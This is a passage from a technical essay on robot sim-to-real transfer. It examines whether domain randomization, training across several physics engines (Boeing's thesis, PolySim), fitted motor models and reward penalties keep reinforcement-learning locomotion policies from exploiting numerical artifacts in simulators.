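Here ω is 100 per second, so ωh is 0.1 and the energy grows by 1% at every step. The foot stays in contact for half an oscillation, π/ω, which is about 31 steps, so it leaves the floor with about 37% more energy than it had on landing. A policy rewarded for speed or jump height could exploit this gain at every bounce.

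Randomizing the parameters changes the size of the bonus but does not remove it:

| Change to the simulation | Energy gained per bounce |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Stiffness 30% lower or higher | 30% or 43% |
| Mass 50% lower or higher | 55% or 29% |
| Time step halved to 0.5 ms | 17% |
| Semi-implicit Euler instead of explicit | Less than 1% either way |

For the last row, the program was changed slightly to use semi-implicit Euler, which computes the new velocity first and uses that, instead of the old velocity, to move the foot. The energy then fluctuates slightly during the contact but returns almost to its starting value by the time the foot leaves.

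Current engines move each body with its updated velocity instead of using explicit Euler for contact, so the example illustrates the argument but does not describe a fault in MuJoCo or PhysX.

In this example, however, randomizing a parameter can offset the numerical error, though it cannot correct it. Explicit Euler acts on the foot like a damper with a coefficient of −k·h, or −10 N·s/m. Adding 10 N·s/m of damping to the floor cancels the energy gain, and this is only 5% of the damping needed to stop the foot from bouncing at all. If an engineer drew the floor's damping from a range above 10 N·s/m, the robot would no longer gain energy by bouncing, even with the same integrator, although every bounce would still be too high. This works only if the engineer randomizes floor damping, and few do.

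A second engine would have a similar effect, even if no one had identified the error. Suppose it uses implicit Euler, which computes both updates from the new values and removes energy where explicit Euler adds it. The same foot would lose about 27% of its energy per bounce. A policy trained half in each engine could not rely on gaining energy. If the second engine also used explicit Euler, the policy could exploit the same error in both.

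### Agreement between engines

Boeing (2009) developed the idea in *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer*, a doctoral thesis on evolving robot controllers. Jakobi's method required a designer to separate the base set, which a controller may rely on, from the implementation aspects, which it should ignore. Boeing proposed using several independently written engines to make this separation. The behavior the engines share serves as the base set, and their differences supply the variation that Jakobi would have added by hand.

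Boeing gives the example of a foot striking the ground. In one engine, the same movement always brings the foot down at the same instant, and a controller can come to depend on that timing. Another engine may detect the collision differently or use a less accurate integrator, so the foot lands slightly earlier or later. A controller that has to produce walking in both engines must tolerate the difference. Boeing states that the method assumes each engine matches reality in more respects than it departs from it.

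Boeing wrote a common software interface so that one robot model could run in many physics engines, and used it to compare thirteen engines on friction, bouncing, collision detection and other tests. No engine performed adequately on every test.

The main experiment used Andy 2, a two-legged robot 35 cm tall. A genetic algorithm evolved walking gaits over 500 generations, either in one engine or in four together. Gaits consistently scored higher in some engines than in others, for example well above ODE in Novodex (later PhysX). Boeing therefore rescaled the scores in each engine by their mean and spread in the previous generation before adding them, so that no engine would dominate the total.

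This filter was also stricter than an average, because a gait that met the conditions for stopping a trial early in any one engine received a total score of zero. Suppose, using the point values from the earlier randomization example, that an exploit earns 150 points in three engines and 20 in the fourth, where the robot falls. Its average is 117.5, which beats a sound gait that earns 100 everywhere. If the fall stops the trial, the exploit scores zero under Boeing's rule.

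Every gait that Boeing evolved in several engines walked on the real robot, while some evolved in a single engine did not. In an earlier experiment with a different robot and one highly detailed simulator, only two of four gaits worked, and the better one averaged 4.1 steps before the robot fell. Boeing thinks the two failed gaits likely relied on behavior found only in the simulator. But worn motors, flexible plastic joints and jittery servos also hampered that robot. Boeing did not vary how the simulator modeled contact to see which gaits depended on it, so the experiments are evidence about transfer, but the role of exploits remains a conjecture.

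The evolution records also show a weakness in relying on agreement between engines. At around generation 350, the best gait's scores rose in three engines and fell in the fourth. Boeing writes that the fourth engine might have been wrong, the other three might have shared a mistaken assumption, such as the same collision method, or both. Only a test on the real robot could have settled it, because the simulation results would look the same whether the gait exploited a flaw shared by three engines or was sound and the fourth engine simulated it badly.

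Adding engines also slows evolution. Boeing estimated that evolution took 1.8 times as long with two engines as with one, and about four and a half times as long with five. Boeing and Braunl (2012) later presented the approach in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, describing the differences between simulators as a source of variation for producing robust controllers.

### Ensembles inside one engine

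Other researchers built ensembles from several versions of one dynamics model. In *Ensemble-CIO*, Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov (2015) planned motions for a small humanoid robot by optimizing each movement to succeed across models with different physical parameters, then ran the results on the real robot. They planned individual movements rather than training a neural network to respond to whatever happened.

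Rajeswaran and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to neural-network policies in *EPOpt*. Their method can train a policy to maximize the average of only its worst results, such as the worst 10%.

This makes a large difference to an exploit that usually works. Suppose the exploit earns 150 points in 90% of the draws and 20 in the rest. It averages 137 points, so ordinary training favors it over the sound gait, which earns 100. Over the worst tenth of the draws, the exploit earns only 20, so EPOpt would favor the sound gait. Boeing's rule of giving zero for one early stop works similarly.

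In both projects, though, the members of the ensemble differed in quantities such as mass and friction but shared the engine's contact calculation. In the bouncing-foot example, every member would have added energy, so even the worst result would have been inflated. A stricter objective helps against exploits that fail in a few of the simulators, but stopping an exploit that works in all of them requires adding a simulator in which it fails.

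### How PolySim combines engines

In PolySim, Lei and colleagues train one policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in three simulators at once: IsaacGym and IsaacSim, both built by Nvidia on PhysX, and Genesis, which follows MuJoCo's convention for contact. A central program holds the policy and sends its actions to separate programs, each running one simulator. These programs return the robot's new states and rewards, and the central program uses the experience from all of them in the same update. Earlier frameworks such as HumanoidVerse let engineers switch between simulators but did not train one policy in several at once.

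A translation layer makes the simulators as similar as possible by matching their friction settings, motor models, controller gains, gravity and time steps, and by converting units and joint ranges so that an action has the same meaning in each simulator. In principle, the remaining differences are mainly between contact solvers and integrators, which are the differences that the argument for several engines concerns. But matching the settings does not quite match the physics, because the same friction coefficient can have different effects in two engines, as in the cube tosses of Acosta and colleagues.

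### The theorem and its assumption

Lei and colleagues also present a theorem that a mixture of engines has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single engine. They define the gap as the largest difference, over all policies under consideration, between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. The gap is directly relevant to exploits because it limits how far a policy's simulated return can exceed its real one.

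The proof starts with the physics of a single step. Given a state s and an action a, reality produces a next state from some distribution T₀, and engine i produces one from its own distribution Tᵢ. The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁ between the two is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the outcomes of one distribution to obtain the other. The engine's error is the worst value over all states and actions:

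Δᵢ = sup W₁(T₀, Tᵢ).

The gap Gᵢ then has an upper bound,

Gᵢ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · L · Δᵢ,

where γ is the discount factor and L measures how quickly the expected future reward changes from one state to a neighboring one. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 99, which reflects how small errors can build up over many steps.

A mixture chooses engine i with probability wᵢ at each step, so its distribution is T_Q = Σ wᵢTᵢ. Lei and colleagues take the weights that bring the mixture closest to reality and assume that this mixture is strictly closer than any single engine. Its upper bound is then lower too, but they have assumed most of what they conclude.

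The picture of reality as a point surrounded by simulators makes the assumption look more natural than it is. Suppose a real foot rebounds at 0.5 m/s, while engine A predicts 0.4 and engine B predicts 0.6. An equal mixture predicts 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half, never 0.5, so it is always off by 0.1, just like each engine alone. In general, if the real outcome is definite, the mixture's distance from it is the weighted average of the engines' distances, so in any one situation a mixture cannot be closer than its best engine.

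A mixture can still reduce the worst error over all situations if the engines have different weaknesses. Suppose engine A is off by 1 mm when a foot lands and by 9 mm when it slides, and engine B has the reverse errors. Each has a worst error of 9 mm, while an equal mixture is off by 5 mm in both situations. But if both engines are off by 9 mm when a foot slides, so is every mixture of them. The assumption is plausible for engines with unrelated faults but fails for engines that share their worst fault. Le Lidec and colleagues found that the common contact models go wrong mainly in sliding, though in different ways.

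Training does not adjust the weights to find a better mixture, even where one exists. Lei and colleagues do not describe a search for the weights, which in practice depend on how many simulated robots each engine runs. Bad weights can make a mixture less accurate than a single engine. If A were off by 1 mm everywhere and B by 9 mm everywhere, an equal mixture would be off by 5 mm, and training in A alone would be better.

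The theorem also describes a slightly different procedure from PolySim's. Its mixture can switch engines at every step, but each simulated robot in PolySim stays in one engine. A policy with a memory like Dactyl's might be able to tell which engine it was in and use an exploit only in the engine where it works.

Finally, a lower upper bound does not prove a smaller gap, since the actual gap may be well below either bound. To address this, Lei and colleagues assert that some policies come arbitrarily close to the single-engine bound, but that cannot be true of every set of policies. In their abstract, they claim only a tighter upper bound, which is all the proof supports, given its assumption.

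### Results in an unseen engine

To test PolySim, Lei and colleagues trained policies to reproduce 14 recorded human motions of varying difficulty. Training lasted 10,000 to 20,000 iterations, depending on the motion. An attempt failed if the average error in the positions of the robot's body parts exceeded 0.5 m at any moment. They then ran the unchanged policies in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. They left out parameter randomization to isolate the effect of combining engines.

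The table gives the success rates, in percent, of five training setups from Lei and colleagues. The MuJoCo figure for the setup with all three simulators is calculated from the improvements they report over each simulator alone.

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 12.1 |
| IsaacGym | 100 | 32.1 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 3.6 |
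| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| All three | 92.9 | 100 | 56.4 |

Lei and colleagues emphasize the improvement of 52.8 percentage points over IsaacSim, but IsaacSim was the weakest of the three engines. The improvement over IsaacGym, the best single engine, was 6.4 points, which is less than the 7.1 points that each of the 14 motions accounts for. Chance differences between training runs could be as large. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies with 100 random seeds each for *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* and found that success in a second engine often varied widely with the seed.

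An engineer would not know in advance that IsaacGym was the right choice, and one who picked among the three simulators at random could expect a success rate of 22% in MuJoCo. By combining them, PolySim performed at least as well as the best one without anyone having to identify it. This protects against a bad choice of engine, which is a real practical benefit but a smaller one than the argument for several engines implies.

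The results for two engines weaken the argument further. Lei and colleagues describe the gains from combining engines as more than additive, citing the IsaacSim and Genesis pair, which reached 40% success in IsaacGym although neither engine reached 15% alone. In MuJoCo, however, the same pair reached 10%, slightly less than Genesis alone. If each added engine removed more of the behavior that depends on a particular solver, success in an unseen engine should not fall.

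The pattern of failures also makes it doubtful that contact solvers are the main cause. IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use PhysX, yet policies trained in IsaacSim succeeded only 14.3% of the time in IsaacGym. Genesis handles contact much as MuJoCo does, but policies trained in Genesis did far worse in MuJoCo than policies trained in IsaacGym. Different versions and settings of PhysX may account for part of the first result. The simulators may also have differed in how they modelled the motors or applied the policy's commands, despite the translation layer. Failures with these causes would reflect ordinary mismatches between simulators rather than exploitation of a simulator's flaws.

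The policies' performance in their original training engine offers another hint. An exploit raises the score in the engine where the policy learned it, so a policy that has to give up an exploit should do worse there. When Lei and colleagues added Genesis to IsaacGym, success in IsaacGym stayed at 100% and the average error in body position fell from 140 to 109 mm. The error in joint positions relative to the robot's root hardly changed, going from 50 to 52 mm. For this pair, at least, adding the second engine did not visibly remove a useful exploit. With all three engines, success in IsaacGym fell to 92.9%, which could reflect a lost exploit or the difficulty of one policy having to work in three simulators.

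#### Several engines against randomization

Several engines are needed only if they remove something that randomization cannot. Lei and colleagues compared the two approaches on a single motion, called Kobe. Policies trained in IsaacGym or IsaacSim with randomized parameters succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. A policy trained in both simulators without randomization also reached 10%, and one trained in all three reached 100%.

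This is the strongest result in PolySim's favor. It fits the argument well because the two Nvidia simulators share an engine, so combining them adds little variety in contact, while Genesis has a different contact model. But Genesis also resembles the test engine, MuJoCo, more than the others do, so the success may have come from either the greater variety or that similarity. The comparison did not include a policy trained only in Genesis with randomized parameters, which would have helped separate the two explanations. One motion is also not enough to rank the methods in general, since the same three-engine training failed in more than 40% of attempts across the full set of motions.

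#### Training in turn or in parallel

Boeing and PolySim both use all the engines at once. A simpler procedure is to train a policy in one engine, then continue training it in the next. Lei and colleagues tried this on five motions, using two or three simulators in various orders.

Training in one simulator after another worked poorly. In simulators not used for training, success rose by only 3.5 percentage points in IsaacSim and 4.9 in Genesis compared with single-engine training, and it fell in IsaacGym and MuJoCo. A third stage could also hurt performance in simulators the policy had already trained in. Success in IsaacGym was 10.7 points lower after three stages than after two. Lei and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier skills when it trains on something new.

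The same effect would weaken the procedure as a filter against exploits. Only the last engine supplies rewards during the last stage, so a policy can learn to exploit that engine with no penalty from the earlier ones. In parallel training, every update includes experience from all the engines, so the penalty applies throughout training.

Training in several simulators in parallel can take only slightly longer than training in the slowest one alone. One PolySim iteration with all three simulators took 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone and 2.1 for IsaacGym alone. An engineer could therefore train two policies in IsaacGym in the time PolySim needs for one, and the policy trained in IsaacGym came within 6.4 points of PolySim's in MuJoCo.

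### Trials on the Unitree G1

Lei and colleagues also ran policies from several combinations of simulators on the real G1, with no further training. They chose difficult motions for which they expected a large gap between simulation and reality, and report that the policies succeeded in all cases. They do not give the number of attempts, success rates or tracking errors for the robot.

For these trials, they added parameter randomization to the multi-engine training, but they report no trial of a single-engine policy trained with the same randomization. The success on the robot is therefore not evidence that the additional engines helped. In other projects, policies trained with randomization alone had already transferred to real robots, and a single-engine policy might have performed these motions equally well.

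## The case that modelling and controller design do most of the work

Some roboticists hold that ordinary mismatches between simulator and robot and poor controller design cause most failed transfers, and that policies succeed once engineers get the motors, delays, observations and control gains right. On this view, randomization often gets credit for what those changes achieved, so better transfer after randomization is only weak evidence that it removed simulator exploits. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), an overview, gives a similar account of the causes, placing the robot's own dynamics and motors first and contact next.

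### Walking without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie, Da and colleagues used Isaac Gym to train policies for a four-legged robot, the Laikago. Peng, Coumans and colleagues had earlier failed to transfer policies directly to the same model of robot.

The policy does not set motor torques itself. It outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints, as a correction to a reference gait, and a simple controller computes the torque:

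τ = k_p · (q* − q) − k_d · q̇,

where q* is the target angle, q the actual angle and q̇ the joint's speed. The gain k_p determines how hard the joint pulls toward its target. Xie and colleagues used a soft gain of 40 N·m/rad.

The researchers trained three policies for trotting, in which diagonal legs swing together, and three for pacing, in which the two legs on one side do. They did not randomize the dynamics during training. The policies walked on the real robot without further training. The researchers then increased one error at a time and recorded the largest error at which the robot kept its balance for more than 10 seconds. To protect the hardware, they tested only one policy per gait on the robot. The simulated figures below are averages over three policies.

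| Limit of tolerance | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Lowest gain (N·m/rad) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Downhill slope (degrees) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that their policies, trained without randomization, already tolerated larger errors than the ranges used in earlier randomization work. This is clearest for mass, which engineers typically vary by 20%, and less clear for delay and gain. When Xie and colleagues later randomized delay and gain themselves, they used delays of up to 20 ms and gains up to 20 N·m/rad above or below the default, which is more than the unrandomized policies could tolerate. But the real robot's errors were well within what those policies could handle. Its delay was typically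 under 4 ms, and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5%.

### Designs that randomization did not rescue

Peng, Coumans and colleagues had used a much stiffer gain of 220 and had left the body's velocity out of the policy's inputs. Xie and colleagues tested these two choices separately, lowering the stiff gain to 160 because 220 could make the robot unstable. They trained each design with and without randomization of mass, inertia, gain and delay.

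| Policy | Added mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Uphill slope (degrees) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, default design | 20 | 17 | 43 | 13 | Walked |
| Pace, no velocity | 18 | 12 | 22 | 4 | Failed |
| Pace, no velocity, randomized | 9 | 38 | 13 | 4 | Failed |
| Trot, default design | 9 | 17 | 50 | 11 | Walked |
| Trot, stiff gain | 18 | 17 | 18 | 10 | Failed |
| Trot, stiff gain, randomized | 8 | 41 | 12 | 12 | Failed |

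Randomization more than doubled the tolerated delay but reduced the tolerance for added mass, even though mass was one of the randomized quantities. The pacing policies without velocity could not control their sideways drift and often fell sideways. Adding sideways pushes to their training did not help.

The stiff policies' failures involved contact. The policies were sensitive to exactly when a foot touched down, and sometimes kicked a foot backward before it had reached the ground. This sensitivity follows from the controller's formula. If a joint is 0.1 rad from where the policy expected it to be, the torque changes by 4 N·m with the soft gain and by 16 N·m with the stiff gain. The stiff policies depended on the simulator's contact timing, much like the gaits in Boeing's example, and randomizing four other quantities did not remove that dependence. The timing they relied on may have been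 a contact artifact or a correct prediction for a slightly different robot. Varying how the engine computed contact could have distinguished the two, but Xie and colleagues did not do this.

Randomization also slowed the trot when the design was sound. With the default design, the trot reached 1.1 m/s without randomization and 0.9 m/s with it, both in simulation and on the robot. However, randomizing only the delay, up to 20 ms, raised the delay that a policy could tolerate from 17 to 32 ms. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing only quantities with large, known errors.

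Their result is less informative about exploits, because the policies had little chance to learn any. The reward measured how closely the robot followed the reference gait, and going faster than the reference earned nothing extra. By the published formulas, a robot that trotted at 1 m/s but dragged its feet by keeping its swinging legs in the standing posture would lose 93% of the joint-angle reward in the middle of each swing. That is 37% of the total reward available at that moment. A gait that gained speed by sliding would score badly even if the simulator made sliding very effective.

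Xie and colleagues also did not randomize friction or include it in their published tests, explaining that it had not caused significant trouble in practice. They show that randomization is unnecessary for transfer when the design is good and the reward dictates the gait, but they do not test whether randomization is needed to remove exploits when the reward leaves the gait open.

### Motors and delays on the Minitaur

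In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave the policy more freedom. They trained it in Bullet to control the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, rewarding forward speed and penalizing energy use. Their experiments help separate the effects of a better motor model, simulated delay, randomization and fewer observations.

Bullet's default motor model treats a target position as a constraint that the solver satisfies at the end of each time step. A simulated motor can therefore stay stable at gains that make a real one oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced this model with equations for an electric motor, including how torque levels off at high current. They also measured the delay between a motor command and the sensor reading of its effect, which was 3 ms for the robot's microcontroller and typically 15 to 19 ms for the computer running the policy. They then delayed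 the policy's observations in simulation to match.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained three groups of 100 trotting policies. From each group, they took the three with the highest simulated returns and ran each three times on the robot.

- Policies from the original simulator did well in simulation and badly on the robot.
- Policies from the original simulator with random pushes during training did no better in this respect. They too had a large gap between simulation and reality.
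- Policies from the improved simulator with random pushes performed comparably in both.

Policies trained without the motor model or without the delay did not work on the robot, and random pushes did not make up for the omission.

Randomization still helped once the simulator was accurate. It narrowed the gap between simulation and the robot whether the policy received 4 or 12 observations, although it lowered the average return in simulation. The policies with 12 observations, which included the motor angles, did better in simulation but worse on the robot than the policies with 4, which received only the body's tilt and rotation speed. Tan and colleagues think that a larger set of observations makes it easier to overfit to the simulator. The policies that combined randomization with 4 observations gave the best results, and all nine of their runs covered more than three meters without a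 fall.

These results partly support the modelling view. The improved simulator used the same contact solver as the original, so the policies' transfer did not come from correcting contact. Apart from friction, Tan and colleagues left Bullet's contact parameters at their defaults. They also picked the policies with the highest simulated returns, which would favor exploits if any existed. However, the trotting policies could make only small corrections to a reference gait. The galloping policies learned without a reference gait and reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot.

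The original motor model might have been exploitable, since it provided stability that real motors lack. Tan and colleagues could have tested this by running the first group's policies, unchanged, in the improved simulator, but they report only those policies' results in the original simulator and on the robot.

### Learned and fitted motor models

The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly and are fairly easy to describe with equations. ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, has motors that act through gears and springs, which makes them harder to model. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, therefore trained a small neural network to predict the torque at each joint from the joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, using current values and those from 0.01 and 0.02 s earlier. They trained it on less than four minutes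 of recordings from the real robot.

On recordings of a walking policy, the network's torque predictions were off by 0.97 N·m on average, compared with 5.74 N·m for an ideal motor that responds instantly. Policies trained with the network in the simulator walked, ran at 1.5 m/s and got up after falls. Policies trained with the ideal motor could not take a single step on the robot without falling, and neither could policies trained with detailed motor equations that the team had tuned for more than a week.

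Hwangbo and colleagues used the same training procedure in all three cases, with randomization across 30 versions of the robot whose masses varied by up to 15% and joint positions by up to 2 cm. Randomizing the body did not make up for a poor motor model, and the same was true on the Minitaur. But they made no comparison without randomization, so the success of the third policy does not show that the motor model was enough by itself. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) also combines randomization with a motor network, on the Unitree Go1, and reports significant difficulty with transfer before the network was added.

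Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, go furthest in replacing randomization with measurement. They hang the robot in the air and move its legs for about 20 seconds, then search over 4,096 parallel simulations for the parameters that best reproduce the movement. A robot with 12 joints has 49 of these parameters: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot.

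On ANYmal, a policy trained with the fitted model and one trained with a motor network both walked forward at about 0.85 m/s. A policy trained without any motor model failed within about 3 seconds, and a crane caught the robot. None of the three was trained with randomized dynamics as Bjelonic and colleagues define them. They did vary ground friction and pushes, but their definition excludes these.

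The fitting data include no ground contact. Correcting the joint model was enough to make the robot succeed where it had failed, with the engine's contact model unchanged, so a mismatch in the joints very probably caused the failure. A policy trained on the fitted model could still have relied on contact artifacts that did no harm on the robot, or the varied friction or the reward could have kept it from relying on them.

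### Reward penalties as a hidden filter

Engineers usually add penalties to the reward for behavior they do not want. These penalties can exclude exploits directly, without randomization or a second engine. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, list a typical set for a two-legged robot, including:

- a penalty on the square of the motor torques, which discourages violent movements;
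- a penalty on the squared change between one action and the next, which discourages jerky commands;
- a penalty on the speed of a foot that should be standing still, which discourages slipping.

The slip penalty for one foot is 0.5 · (1 − exp(−v²/0.25)), where v is the foot's speed in m/s. Sliding at 0.5 m/s subtracts 0.32 points, about a fifth of the 1.5 points available for moving at the commanded speed. A slip penalty therefore discourages sliding, which is where Le Lidec and colleagues found most of the errors in the common contact models.

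In the earlier example, the exploit earned 150 points and the sound gait earned 100. Suppose the exploit depends on sliding, and a slip penalty takes away 60 of its points. It then earns 90, so training favors the sound gait even in a single simulator. If the engineer also randomizes friction, the policy will still transfer, and it would be easy to credit randomization with removing the exploit, even though the penalty had already made it score lower than the sound gait.

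Penalties do not exclude every exploit, and some can make an exploit more likely. The simulated foot that gained 37% more energy at each bounce would let a robot move fast with little motor effort. A penalty on torque or energy would therefore favor a gait that used this bounce over one that did not.

Hwangbo and colleagues observe that weak penalties on torque and joint speed lead to unnatural motions, while strong ones make the robot stand still. They therefore started the penalties at 30% of full strength and increased them during training, so that the robot learned to move before learning to move well. They also penalized abrupt changes in the policy's output.

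Engineers often choose penalties after watching a robot fail. According to Bjelonic and colleagues, they commonly adjust the reward repeatedly in response to differences between the simulation and the real machine. An engineer who sees a strange shuffle on the robot and adds a penalty against it has removed the behavior by hand. If someone later used the finished reward to compare policies with and without randomization, that exploit would already be gone.

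Bjelonic and colleagues use only four reward terms, for speed, energy, collisions and foot speed at touchdown. They added the last term to reduce gear wear and noise, but it also discourages hard impacts, which physics engines simulate differently.

To separate the effect of penalties from that of randomization, researchers would need to train four groups of policies, with penalties, with randomization, with both and with neither, and then remove the suspected artifact from the simulator. Xie, Hwangbo, Bjelonic and their colleagues all kept the reward fixed while changing the controller or the motor model. Their comparisons test those changes fairly but cannot show how many exploits the reward had already excluded.

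### Random forces instead of random parameters

If randomization works by covering the robot's true parameters, the choice of parameters should matter a great deal. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues tested a much cruder approach called random force injection, in which the simulator adds a random torque to each joint at each step. An extended version also adds a torque offset that stays constant for an episode.

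The random torques make a joint reach its target earlier or later than it otherwise would, which resembles a change in delay, friction or inertia. The constant offset resembles a payload or an error in a joint's position. Policies trained with the extended version enabled two four-legged robots, ANYmal C and the Unitree A1, to walk, including outdoors on uneven ground. In simulation, they coped with changes in mass 62.5% better on average than policies trained with the random torques alone.

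This makes it less likely that randomization helps mainly by including the right masses and friction coefficients. General disturbance seems to provide much of the benefit. But Campanaro and colleagues measured robustness and transfer; they did not measure dependence on simulator artifacts.

They also contradict the simplest reading of Xie and colleagues. On the A1, a policy trained without randomization failed to transfer. Randomizing over wide ranges taken from another project made the robot move conservatively, while narrower ranges allowed faster and more dynamic movement. Their results agree with Xie and colleagues that too much randomization hurts performance, but not on whether a robot can do without it.

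The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. During training, random noise was added to the Laikago policies' target angles, as is usual in reinforcement learning. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.08 rad, which the gain of 40 converts into a random torque of roughly 3 N·m at each joint. Training "without randomization" therefore already included something like random force injection. Every policy in that study was trained with this noise, so it cannot explain why some designs failed, but it may have helped make the successful ones robust.

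Random torques also miss some effects, such as slow response, so *HiLo* (2025), which applies the method to a humanoid, adds delayed actions. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares ordinary randomization, the extended method and a new form of torque disturbance on the humanoid TOCABI. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, policies from every training run tested with ordinary randomization fell, while the extended method worked for some runs and the new one for all. A soft mat changes how the feet make contact, so disturbing the joints can evidently help with ground that the simulator did not represent.

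### Adapting to one robot and one floor

Engineers can also adapt a policy to the conditions it will face, instead of preparing it for a wide range. Dai and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on a point-footed, two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. They trained policies in Isaac Sim and tested them in MuJoCo under two difficult conditions: a 15 kg payload and a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

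| Method | Success with payload (%) | Success on low friction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3 | 54 |
| Wide randomization | 0 | 0 |
| Wide randomization with online adaptation | 70 | 95 |
| System identification | 96 | 0 |
| Adaptation in a learned model | 97 | 99 |

Both conditions fell outside the narrow randomization range but inside the wide one. The wide range produced a robot that walked on its knees, and its low center of mass kept it stable in very different simulations. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because they required upright walking. This gait is an extreme case of the conservatism Xie and colleagues described, and it shows that a behavior can be stable enough to survive wide randomization and still be useless.

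For system identification, they adjusted the simulator's payload and friction until it best reproduced recorded movements, then trained a policy with those values. This worked for the payload. But the friction estimate was 0.89 instead of 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time. A policy trained on a measured model can therefore fail because of one bad estimate, in this case of a contact parameter.

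The paper's method replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from the previous 16 steps. The network learns first from simulation, then from about 30 minutes of data collected under the target condition, and the policy continues training inside it. On the real robot, the adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on an oiled surface, while the policy with narrow randomization failed every trial. That comparison did not include the wide-randomization policy. The network also had target data that neither randomized policy received, so the simulated comparison reflects the value of those data as well as the method.

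A learned model adds a new source of exploits. When Dai and colleagues trained one on data from a single policy, it predicted steady walking for a second policy that immediately collapsed in the physics simulator. They therefore penalize the policy when several versions of the network's final layers disagree, a sign that the situation is unlike the model's training data. Without this penalty, success on low friction fell from 94% to 78% in a separate simulated test. They attribute the drop to policies exploiting regions where the model is uncertain. Letting the policy practice for 1,000 predicted steps at a time instead of 100 reduced success to 13%, as prediction errors accumulated. The learned model was still an imperfect simulator, so the researchers still needed a filter.

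### What measured models cost and leave out

Defenders of randomization can reply that measured models take a lot of work to build and are never complete. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart to weigh and measure its pieces, and still had to estimate inertia by assuming uniform density. Hwangbo and colleagues say constructing equations for ANYmal's motors takes at least three weeks, even with a similar published model to start from. The method of Bjelonic and colleagues needs much less data, but fitting takes 10 to 24 hours per robot, and heat and wear change the values afterward.

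Some quantities vary too much for a single measurement to be enough. Tan and colleagues randomized battery voltage because it depends on the charge, motor strength because motors wear, and friction because the robot might walk on different carpets. They combined measurement with randomization by setting the ranges from measured values plus a safety margin. Simulating a random delay also requires a model of delay. Removing Dactyl's group of added effects badly hurt transfer, but that group likewise combined modelled backlash and delay with random variation, so the result can't be attributed to modelling or randomization alone.

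The best-supported motor models also do not cover contact simulation, which produces contact artifacts. Bjelonic and colleagues list better contact parameters as future work that would use force sensors in the robot's feet or force plates in the floor. Until engineers can measure those parameters, randomization or another physics engine may be the only practical way to vary contact.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to both approaches in *Too Much of a Good Thing*. They argue that too much randomization makes policies overly cautious, while an accurate model can make learning harder and tie a team to the one simulator it has calibrated. Their main example is a large humanoid. If every dimension of a robot doubles, the joint gain needed to hold it up becomes about 16 times as large, but the available motor torque becomes only 8 times as large. The random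 movements at the start of training then reach the motors' limits at half the joint error they would in the smaller robot, so the policy learns little from them.

Morgenstein and colleagues first trained a policy for the humanoid Apollo in IsaacLab, using a simplified robot with soft gains, no delay and no torque limits. They trained a second network to predict the resulting motion, then trained a new policy to imitate that motion in a carefully calibrated MuJoCo model. The new policy walked on the real robot without further training. The MuJoCo stage could filter out some exploits, because a motion that depended on false physics in IsaacLab would be hard to reproduce there. Unlike in a cross-engine test, the policy learns again in the second engine, so it can adjust to that engine or find new exploits in it. Morgenstein and colleagues describe only this case and do not compare it quantitatively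 with training in MuJoCo from the start.

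## Whether changing parameters reaches the source of an artifact

The argument for using several engines depends on the claim that varying parameters does not remove some artifacts. Researchers can check this for a particular artifact by changing one setting at a time and seeing whether the artifact goes away. Zhou and colleagues did this with SimuGuard, the replay tool described earlier, and traced a common artifact to a single number in PhysX's source code.

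Most of the experiments use RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX 5.3.1 with a 4 ms step. In one recorded episode, LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 m/s to 22 m/s in one physics step, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure. The can weighs 10 g, so it has gained about 2.4 J, enough to lift it 24 m.

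### Finding motion that nothing explains

SimuGuard wraps the function that advances the engine by one step. It records the motor commands before each step, and the position and velocity of every body and the force and depth of every contact after it. A video would miss the ejection, which happens between two camera frames.

The tool then searches the recording for sudden motion. It flags an object that touched something in the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. Within 240 ms the object must also travel at least 4 cm, and either fly freely for 16 ms or stay in violent contact with its container. Two comparisons then discard motion with an ordinary cause:

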